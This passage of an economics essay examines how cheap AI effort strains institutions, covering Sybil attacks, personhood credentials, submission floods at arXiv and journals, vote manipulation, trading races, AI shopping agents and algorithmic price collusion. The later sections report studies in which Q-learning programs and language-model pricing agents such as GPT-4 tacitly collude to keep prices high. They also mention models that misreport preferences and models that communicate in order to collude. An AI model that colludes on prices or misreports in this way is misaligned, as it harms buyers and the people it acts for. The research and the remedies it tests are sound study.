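Computing puzzles are another way to limit how many names one participant can get, but Douceur showed that all newcomers have to solve them at the same time. If a puzzle takes an hour and newcomers may solve it whenever they like, one machine can get a hundred names in a hundred hours. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because if three vouchers are enough, someone who already has three names can admit as many more as he wants. Douceur concluded that without a central authority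 to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

### Checking who is behind a name

Conitzer and Yokoo explain that it is enough for an authority to check at least two names in every group that could belong to one person and would benefit that person. In the berth auction, the authority would ask both winners for identification. The captain can provide it for only one of them, so the authority removes the other. The remaining bid of 9 loses to the company's 10. In an election that A leads by 60 votes to 40, officials need to verify only 41 of A's voters. This is probably the smallest sufficient fix for a one-off sale or vote, if the authority can delay the result until the checks are done.

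A platform that people use every day needs something more permanent. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues build on earlier "proof of personhood" systems to propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, first uses an offline step, such as an appearance in person, to confirm that the applicant is a person who does not already have one of its credentials. The holder's device can then give an online service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the credential is valid and discloses nothing else. The service receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns but cannot be matched with the pseudonyms they use elsewhere. A forum can therefore limit each person to one account and prevent someone it has banned from simply coming back under a new name.

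These credentials do not distinguish one AI agent from another. *Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 paper on AI agents and blockchains, points out that an agent has no body to show that it is unique and costs almost nothing to duplicate. It lists model fingerprints, statements from operators and deposits as possible substitutes. Fingerprints seem the least useful for counting owners, since agents with different owners often run the same model. A deposit again puts a price on each name, so the richest owner can have the most agents.

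Registering each agent to a person or company avoids the question of what makes an agent unique. Hadfield and Koh note that human identity is itself partly a legal construction: the Qin dynasty imposed surnames to make taxation easier, and companies today must register before they can sue. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Its every action would carry a digital certificate traceable to those owners. Unless the law limited how many A-corps a person could own, any rule based on the number of participants would have to count owners rather than A-corps. Whether the owners should be liable for everything the agents do is a separate question.

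### Privacy and exclusion

Many people have good reasons not to identify themselves online, and anonymity protects those who criticise oppressive governments. A personhood system can look especially threatening if it collects biometric data, as does a design that relies on iris patterns, described in a later paper also called *Personhood Credentials*. Adler and colleagues reply that their definition does not require biometrics, and that a holder's activity must remain untraceable even if issuers and services share their records. They also argue that without such a tool, institutions may respond to a flood of AI-run accounts by demanding full legal identification. This second argument depends on how serious the threat is, and it does not reassure someone who doubts that the issuer will build the system as promised.

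The other objection is that some people will be unable to get a credential, perhaps because they lack documents or cannot reach an office, and will lose access to any service that requires one. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers that rely on different evidence, such as government documents, social connections or biometrics. This should let more people in, and it reduces the power of any single issuer. But each issuer can enforce a limit of one credential only among its own applicants, so a person who qualifies with three issuers may be able to get three credentials. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a certifying authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities, and in practice it can ensure that nobody has two only through manual or in-person checks, which are expensive on a large scale.

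Some institutions can tolerate a few extra names per person to exclude fewer people. If nobody can have more than three names, a vote of 800 to 200 must reflect a majority of the people voting, because at least 267 people cast the 800 votes and at most 200 cast the others. A vote of 600 to 400 might not, since as few as 200 people could have cast the 600 votes and as many as 400 could have cast the others.

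## Rules that depend on effort, time and calculation being costly

An institution can be flooded with submissions even when nobody uses more than one name. Many funders and journals never set a limit on submissions because each one took days or months to write. That effort limited who applied and how often without a written rule, so people who now let software do the writing aren't breaking one. Other institutions depend in the same way on limits to how fast people can react or how much they can calculate.

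### Ten grants and a cheaper application

A foundation offers ten grants of 1,000 each to applicants who are all equally good. With n applicants, each can expect 10,000/n on average. People keep applying as long as this exceeds the cost of applying, c, so the number of applications settles at

n = 10,000/c.

Suppose 100 people apply to a foundation when an application takes 100 units of time and effort, and 10,000 apply when software cuts that to 1. The foundation's staff can read 200 applications, so they could read all of them before the software but only one in fifty after it.

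The applicants are no better off. They used to pay 100 each for a one in ten chance of a grant, and now they pay 1 each for a one in a thousand chance. Either way they spend 10,000 in total, which is as much as the foundation gives away. If reading an application costs the foundation 5, reading all 10,000 would now cost 50,000, five times the value of the grants.

Because these applicants are equally good, the foundation could pick ten at random and lose nothing. A flood of applications does more harm when applicants differ, since the effort of applying may have been keeping weaker ones away. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained when a requirement can separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. In his model, employers cannot observe ability, but they can see who has a degree. Even if the degree teaches nothing, it can reveal ability as long as able people can get one more easily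 than others, but not if it is just as hard for everyone.

Suppose 100 people have good projects. Writing an application costs each of them 60, because they have already done most of the thinking, and costs anyone else 150. When these 100 apply, each receives 100 on average, so applying is worthwhile only for them. The table shows what happens as software changes the two costs, assuming that everyone with a good project still applies and that the foundation awards the grants at random.

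| Cost with a good project | Cost without one | Applications | Share with good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 100 | 100% |
| 30 | 75 | 133 | 75% |
| 60 | 60 | 166 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

In the third row, the software helps only people without good projects, and sorting breaks down although the good applicants work as hard as before. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that something similar has happened to research papers. Readers used to take a fluent, well-organised manuscript as evidence of good research, and generative AI has broken that link.

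### The floods of 2025 and 2026

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on the repository arXiv before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes an unwritten rule that arXiv's volunteer moderators applied before AI: they restricted submitters who were well above the recognisable practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026.

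arXiv tightened its rules several times. It began to require that review and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first, as The Decoder reported. An e-mail address from a reputable institution used to be enough for a first submission, but Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January newcomers have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the evidence it looks for, such as citations of papers that do not exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports doubts among research-integrity experts that anyone could police the ban at scale. Submissions still reached a record in September, and on 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new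 papers a month.

Journals have had similar trouble. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after the launch of ChatGPT, mostly because of manuscripts with substantial AI-generated text. Editors were much more likely to reject these manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. Submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* tripled in a year. Lawford lists several new rules.

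| Journal | New rule |
|---|---|
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | An annual quota for each author, with an adjustment for co-authors |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | From 2027, three submissions per author a year, with no more than two desk rejections |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions per author in any 24 months |
| *California Management Review* | A submission fee, because earlier caps had not been enough |

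The pressure on reviewers began before AI. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites data from a major submission system in which review invitations more than doubled while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. Editors were therefore sending more than twice as many invitations to get about the same number of reviews.

Some institutions temporarily restricted submissions or removed the reward for them. The social-science repository SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had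 turned out to be real. In the grant model, removing the prize stops all applications, but curl could expect some reports to continue because people also look for flaws out of interest or for reputation.

### Fees, deposits, lotteries and quotas

The foundation could respond to its 10,000 applications in four ways.

| Repair | Applications received | Applications read |
|---|---|---|
| A fee of 49 | 200 | 200 |
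| A deposit, returned unless the application is hopeless | 10,000 if all are competent | 200 |
| A lottery for 200 reading places | 10,000 | 200 |
| One application per person | 10,000 if all come from different people | 200 |

The fee brings the total cost of applying to 50, so 200 people apply. They still spend 10,000 between them, but 9,800 of it goes to the foundation, which can use it to pay its readers. Under the old system, the whole 10,000 went into filling in forms.

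However, a fee costs good and bad applicants the same, so it improves the pool only if good applicants expect to win more often. Fourie (2026) argues in *The Price of Submission* that journal fees select the authors who value an attempt most, whose papers may not be the best. His census of 500 economics journals found that 113 charge for submissions, including 68 per cent of the top 50 and 2 per cent of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143.

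Fourie also argues that waiting deters submissions, much as a fee does. Economists may submit a paper to only one journal at a time, so every rejection delays them by months, and a slow journal can manage with a lower fee. But an author with twenty papers can wait for twenty decisions at once, so delay does little to limit someone who writes quickly. If one journal's fee deters an author, the author may submit the paper to the next journal down instead. Fees therefore reduce reviewers' total work only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

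A deposit can restore the difference in costs that Spence's argument depends on. Suppose the foundation keeps a deposit of 100 whenever its readers judge an application hopeless, which they do for 5 per cent of good applications and 80 per cent of poor ones. Once read, a good application loses 5 on average and a poor one loses 80. If the foundation reads 200 applications and awards ten grants, the average application it reads can expect to win 50, so only good applicants will apply. This holds even if the staff read only a random sample, as long as unread applications get their deposits back and cannot win. But applicants need to have 100 to spare and to trust the readers.

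The public-administration journal's limit on desk rejections works somewhat like a deposit, except that authors risk their right to submit rather than money, which is easier on authors without funds.

A lottery for reading places is free to enter and treats everyone alike, but it does not discourage anyone from applying, and it rewards people who enter under several names. If many authors value an attempt equally, a fee may need to be combined with a lottery because, as Fourie notes, a slight increase in the fee could drive them all away at once.

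A quota works well if 200 people apply fifty times each, but does nothing about 10,000 people who apply once each. The problem at arXiv seems closer to the first case. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers also count towards arXiv's limit, since moderators have to look at them.

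Lawford compares quotas and fees that produce the same number of submissions. Suppose each author has ten papers, with values spread at random between 0 and 1, and reviewers can handle an average of two per author. Under a quota of two, authors submit their best two papers, whose average value is 0.86. A fee that leads authors to submit only papers worth more than 0.8 raises the average to 0.90, because an author with four strong papers can submit all four.

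But authors differ in how easily they can pay. If half of them can easily afford the fee and submit every paper above 0.6, while the other half submit nothing, reviewers still receive two papers per author on average, but the average quality is only 0.80. As AI gives each author more papers to choose from, the fee needed to limit total submissions rises and can completely exclude authors who are less able to pay. In Lawford's model, those authors remain excluded even after the difference in average quality eventually fades.

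The quota's advantage depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. At one conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Lawford cites a survey at another conference, in computer science, where the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70 per cent, when the actual rate was about 25 per cent. Such overconfidence does not harm the quota, because the quota uses only the ranking.

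Quotas are also easy to get around. Because arXiv counts a joint paper only against the quota of the person who uploads it, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns uploading. Counting each paper in full against every co-author's quota would prevent this but discourage collaboration. Authors can also submit to venues without quotas, and the total number of submissions can still grow if more people start to submit.

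All four repairs ration the time of existing readers. Törnberg proposes increasing the number of reviews by having the operators of AI research agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. He acknowledges that this could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews. Kostakos would reduce the work of reading by asking for a 1,500-word brief and an appendix that software can check. People would then judge only whether the research was worth doing. But if every journal used similar models to check the appendices, the journals would tend to miss the same errors.

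### Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

When a voting rule lets a voter gain from a dishonest ballot, he still has to work out which ballot to cast. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard that is. Under Borda's points method, it is easy for someone who knows how everyone else will vote. He puts the candidate he wants to elect first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can receive that place's points without overtaking the first candidate. If no remaining candidate fits a place, no ballot he could cast will elect his preferred candidate.

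They also found a rule for which no known method always finds a successful dishonest ballot quickly. The rule compares the candidates in pairs, and whoever wins the most comparisons wins the election. If candidates tie, the rule adds up the wins of the rivals each has beaten, and the highest total wins. Officials can work out the winner quickly, but finding a successful dishonest ballot is NP-complete. A method that always did so quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses to elect its parliament.

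This protection depends on the number of candidates. With five, there are only 120 possible rankings, and a patient voter can try them all. With ten, there are 3.6 million. A person who needed a minute for each would take about seven years, but a computer can finish almost at once. Computers may therefore remove the protection in elections where trying every ranking by hand would take too long.

NP-completeness also describes only the hardest cases, so a voting rule can be hard to manipulate in a few elections and easy to manipulate in the rest. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved in 2008 that this is a general problem for three-candidate rules that treat all candidates alike and are not close to a dictatorship. Under these rules, for at least one voter, a dishonest ballot chosen at random succeeds with a probability that shrinks no faster than one over the number of voters. Other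 researchers extended the result to more candidates. When Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote on simulated and real elections, a computer could nearly always quickly find a manipulation or show that none existed.

The theorem assumes that every combination of ballots is equally likely, which is not true of real electorates. A manipulator also has to know or guess how others will vote, and in a large secret ballot that is probably a bigger obstacle than the calculation. It is less of an obstacle in small committees and in markets where agents can see one another's preferences, as the language models could when they misreported under the Boston mechanism. A designer who wants calculation to be a barrier needs problems that are hard in almost every case, like those cryptographers look for when they design digital signatures.

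### Races between trading firms

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Small differences in arrival time mattered less when people took seconds to react to news. Suppose a trading firm offers shares at 100.01, and news then raises their value to 100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while nine equally fast rivals try to buy at the old price. The firm has a one in ten chance of cancelling in time, and otherwise it loses 0.04 on each share. To cover such losses, it widens the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

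Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) measured the effect with two securities that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moves, a fast trader can profit from the difference until the other catches up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated the total for this pair at about $75 million a year. Faster equipment changed who won the money without reducing the amount. Like the grant applicants, the firms spend heavily competing for a prize that does not grow with their efforts. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

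They propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes all the trades at a single price. If one firm is a tenth of a millisecond faster than another, its speed matters only for news that arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond, which is one thousandth of the interval. For all other news, several firms can bid for the underpriced shares in the same auction, and this price competition benefits the seller by pushing the price up to 100.05.

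The case for rebuilding the market depends more on the total cost of the races than on what any one investor loses. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races in London's largest shares and put the cost at about half a basis point, or 50 pence on £10,000 of trading. One objection to reform is that this is too small to justify it. But the three also estimated that removing the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

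Traders also object that they can't be sure of buying in one market and selling in another simultaneously if one market makes them wait. Adoption is harder still because exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and an exchange that changes alone may lose business to others. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. A less drastic alternative is to delay incoming orders briefly, which gives a firm time to update its old prices if the exchange exempts those updates from the delay.

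### AI agents that buy and sell

Speed can be an advantage even when no rule makes it one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes or services and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. A purchase had value to the customer only if it met every requirement, and the researchers measured that value minus the price.

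Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received the three best matches for each request. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading models still did better than a method that chose the cheapest business with the right menu. That method ignored the extras, which the agents could ask about.

When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini contacted all of them but did not choose better. Searching takes an agent almost no effort, but it still has to compare what it finds, so easy search alone doesn't produce the careful shopper that economic models assume.

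All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. Businesses in such a market would gain more by investing in speed than in food, much as trading firms invest in faster cables. The platform could deliver proposals together, as in a batch auction. That would remove the reward for replying a second earlier, but an agent might still prefer the proposal at the top of the list.

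The experiment used invented customers and businesses, and its models date from 2025, so newer models may choose better. It also did not include human shoppers, who often settle for an early offer too. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that researchers too often compare agents with near-omniscient ideals instead of with the people they would replace.

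### What cheap effort makes possible

Some good rules have also gone unused because they take too much effort. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) discusses both the market designs that AI agents could make practical and the congestion that agents cause. In the job market, for example, it makes sense for each applicant to have an agent write tailored cover letters for many jobs, but employers then have more applications to screen and find it harder to identify the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore costly signals, for example by charging for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

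Deferred acceptance is one design that could become practical in large markets, where applicants would have to rank all the options they might accept. Few job seekers could rank a thousand employers the way families rank a handful of schools, but an agent could work out such a ranking from a plain-language description of what its client wants and from the client's past choices. Agents could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of how the employer will interpret the question, but if every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, asking reveals nothing about her.

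Haggling may return as well. People stop bargaining partly because they run out of time or patience, but an agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and start more than a year in advance. This could get its client a better price, but if both sides negotiate this way, they may use a lot of computing to divide the same gain.

These designs work only if the agent knows what its client wants. Shahidi and colleagues note that people often cannot state their preferences fully, that agents may misunderstand what they do state, and that small errors can add up when a choice has many aspects. Selling a house mostly involves price and speed, but buying one may involve a dozen considerations. A strategy-proof rule would process an inaccurate ranking of a thousand employers in the same way as an accurate one. Rothschild adds that large platforms profit when customers find it hard to deal with businesses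 elsewhere, so the platforms may prevent some of these gains by restricting which agents can communicate with each other.

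## Pricing algorithms and rules against collusion

To protect buyers, competition law also relies on rival firms finding it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. It forbids them to agree on prices, but in most countries it doesn't forbid them to charge high prices without an agreement.

Suppose two firms sell ice to the harbour's boats. Each earns 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge the competitive price. A firm that undercuts the high price earns 14 a week until the other responds. If the response takes four weeks, undercutting brings in an extra 16. Both firms then earn 6 a week in the price war that follows, which costs the undercutter 4 a week, so undercutting loses money if the war lasts more than four weeks. Each firm may therefore keep its price high just because it expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion. If the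 other firm responds within a day, a two-day price war is enough to deter undercutting.

People find tacit collusion hard because they have to agree on a price, recognise a breach and end a price war using nothing but prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) quotes a survey of laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, although some newer experiments found more of it. Firms that wanted to fix prices therefore usually had to communicate, and communication leaves evidence. Authorities look for communication because they can rarely be certain that collusion caused a high price, and because they cannot observe the rule a human manager follows when responding to rivals (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

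If pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high, buyers would pay too much even though the firms using the programs were obeying the law.

### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether this could happen with Q-learning, a simple method for learning which actions bring the most reward. In each round, two programs each set the price of one firm's product. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the products differed slightly, so the firm with the higher price kept some customers. If each firm considered only the current round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and stored only the two prices from the previous round.

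There are 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of previous prices, and for each pair the program can choose any of 15 new ones. For each of these 3,375 combinations, it stores a number, Q, that estimates the present and future profit from that choice. After each round, it updates the one estimate it has just tested:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. As an example with invented values of Q, suppose both firms charge 1.78 and one program tries 1.58, which has a Q of 6.40. Its profit rises from 0.32 to 0.35. But the rival usually responds to a low price with a low price, so the best Q in the new situation is only 6.10. The updated estimate is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.10), or about 6.36. The estimate for the price cut has fallen, even though the cut raised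 profit that round. A program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without any concept of a rival or a punishment.

The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the price with the highest Q. They still choose randomly two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs, nearly all of which eventually settled on stable strategies. They measured the result by

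Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The pairs reached an average Δ of 85 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, the average ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, which, as economists use the term, requires firms to reward high prices and punish low ones. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let it return to its learned strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The first program also kept its own price low, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent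 on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell further before they recovered, which would be unlikely if they were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

Δ was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Newcomers can also upset a tacit cartel. When an outside firm entered and left the market at random, Δ fell below 60 per cent and price cuts often became profitable. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The new pairs then learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite as fully.

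The experiment's main weakness as a forecast is that the programs learned slowly. In one typical setting, they needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at five minutes a round. But they started to raise prices well before then, and firms could do some of the training in simulations.

### The same learners in two kinds of auction

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly against each other for an item worth the same to both. The programs settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions, where bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Repeated-game theory, however, suggests that tacit collusion should be about equally easy in both.

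The difference comes from what the programs learn by trying different bids. Suppose the item is worth 1 to each program and both bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. In a second-price auction, a program that tries any higher bid wins, pays 0.30 and earns 0.70, so it learns to bid more. In a first-price auction, it pays its own bid, so a higher bid earns more than 0.35 only if it is below 0.65, and half of the possible increases reduce its earnings. The smallest increase earns the most, so the programs outbid each other in small steps and can more easily return to a shared low bid.

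With well-informed human bidders, standard theory predicts the same average revenue from both formats. The choice may therefore matter more to a seller whose bidders are learning programs. Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bidding became more competitive, without a change of format, when bidders were told after each first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won.

Their comparison does not hold for all software. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the auction format made almost no difference when bidders used simple Q-learning, and the number of bidders mattered much more. Second-price auctions brought in more revenue when bidders used contextual bandits, learning methods that adjust to the circumstances of each auction. First-price auctions did better when the programs paced their spending. Sellers would have to test the formats with the kind of software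 their bidders use.

### Collusion or poor learning

The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin object that seemingly collusive outcomes may come from imperfect exploration. A program that stops experimenting before it finds that a lower price would be more profitable will keep its price high, even if no rival would punish a price cut.

Some evidence supports this. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the low bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz found depend on the programs' starting values of Q. Calvano and colleagues themselves discuss an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which firms chose how much to produce. Programs without memory or foresight held back even more output than those with both, although they could not punish anyone.

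But the objection seems weaker for the pricing experiment. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, Δ fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of that. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each program was playing a best reply to the other, and on average the programs missed only 0.2 per cent of the profit they could have made. Equilibrium play became more common with more exploration, and Δ stayed above 70 per cent when the starting values changed. However, Δ rose slightly when the discount factor fell even further, contrary to theory, which does point to imperfect learning.

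If pricing algorithms set high prices by mistake, a firm with better software can profit by undercutting its rivals, and competition may correct the mistake. Better software won't help if retaliation against undercutting keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard programs that make serious mistakes, but firms may not look for a mistake that raises profits for all of them.

Prices can also rise without mistakes or punishment. Suppose one shop updates its prices every hour and its rival only once a week. The slower shop has little reason to cut its prices because it knows the faster one will respond almost immediately. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay show that all firms can charge more when one has faster pricing technology.

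### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4 in the same market. A language model avoids the problem of slow learning because it needs no long training period. In each round, each model received its production cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The two models could communicate only through prices.

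The researchers ran 21 trials of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. One prompt told the model to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices well above 1.47, with an average of 1.69 for the second prompt and a considerably higher one for the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. A merchant could choose either wording in good faith. In a separate test, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, and it said no.

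The models' notes sometimes included warnings against starting a price war. Because such explanations can be misleading, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore had a small effect on prices.

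Actual retaliation was also mild. With the first prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next round, and with the second prompt the response was even smaller. Retaliation this weak would hardly deter a rival who noticed it. When the researchers set the two prompts against each other, the firm with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Prices probably stayed high more because the models predicted a price war than because they retaliated against price cuts.

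Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in repeated first-price auctions with two bidders who valued the item equally. When the bidders were told in their prompts that lower bids mean higher profits, each earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, out of a possible 50 per cent. When they were told that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6 per cent. The bidders knew the lowest bid that would have won, so disclosing that bid does not by itself guarantee competition among language models.

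Newer models still price above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and profits corresponded to a Δ of about 43 per cent, so the model colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had. A follow-up study in 2025 found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reproduced the difference between the prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose prices were also further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

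*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when two identical, patient agents competed, prices rose by 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 57 per cent with a more recent closed model. Differences between the agents weakened the collusion. This gives some reason to worry about sellers who all buy the same software, even if each runs its own copy.

Researchers have tried several remedies in these simulated markets.

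| Remedy | Study | Resulting prices |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to collude | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Below the competitive level, close to cost |
| Warning in the prompt | Garra | Lower, but still above the competitive level |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | Garra | Close to the competitive level |
| A random entrant that competes actively | Garra | Below the competitive level for a market with that entrant |

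The first two results show that an instruction effective in one experiment may work only partly in another. The third remedy works like the fishery's expected fine, qF. In a simulation, the regulator knows the competitive price and can calculate the damages exactly, but a real authority would have to estimate the damages.

Models can also coordinate in ways other than setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided product markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models that could communicate did so to collude.

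### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in an article with the same title as the study.

Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes, or breaks, in how a station set prices. They measured how often it changed prices each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most breaks occurred in the summer of 2017.

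Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a particular station would. They chose this measure because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, and only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, but did not rise if only some did.

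Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software had merely predicted demand better. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This fits tacit collusion. But the method would overstate the software's effect if brands changed something else about their pricing at the same time.

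The data also don't show whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that a2i Systems' product was widely adopted in Germany. The higher margins may therefore come from a shared supplier's pricing rule rather than from separate programs that learned to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software, because the two explanations call for different policies.

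### What competition law can reach

Most lawsuits so far concern pricing software that competitors share. Fisher (2025) describes American cases about rented homes, hotel rooms and health-insurance payments. The plaintiffs allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) give private data to one software company (the hub) and accept the prices it recommends. Existing law can deal with this, because sharing sensitive price information through a common intermediary can be illegal even if the competitors never meet.

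The best-known defendant is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. California and New York passed laws on pricing software in 2025.

| Legal response | What it forbids | Does it reach programs that learn separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition law | Agreements between competitors | No, unless someone can prove an agreement |
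| RealPage settlement | Recommending rents from competitors' current private data; training on such data less than a year old | No |
| California, from January 2026 | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its prices | No |
| New York, from December 2025 | Setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data and recommends rents | No, if each landlord's program uses only its own data and observed prices |

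None of these new rules would cover two landlords who each gave a language model the first prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The rules address the two concerns that the Cato Institute (2026) says motivate such proposals: that a shared tool will recommend the same price to everyone, and that it will pass private data between competitors.

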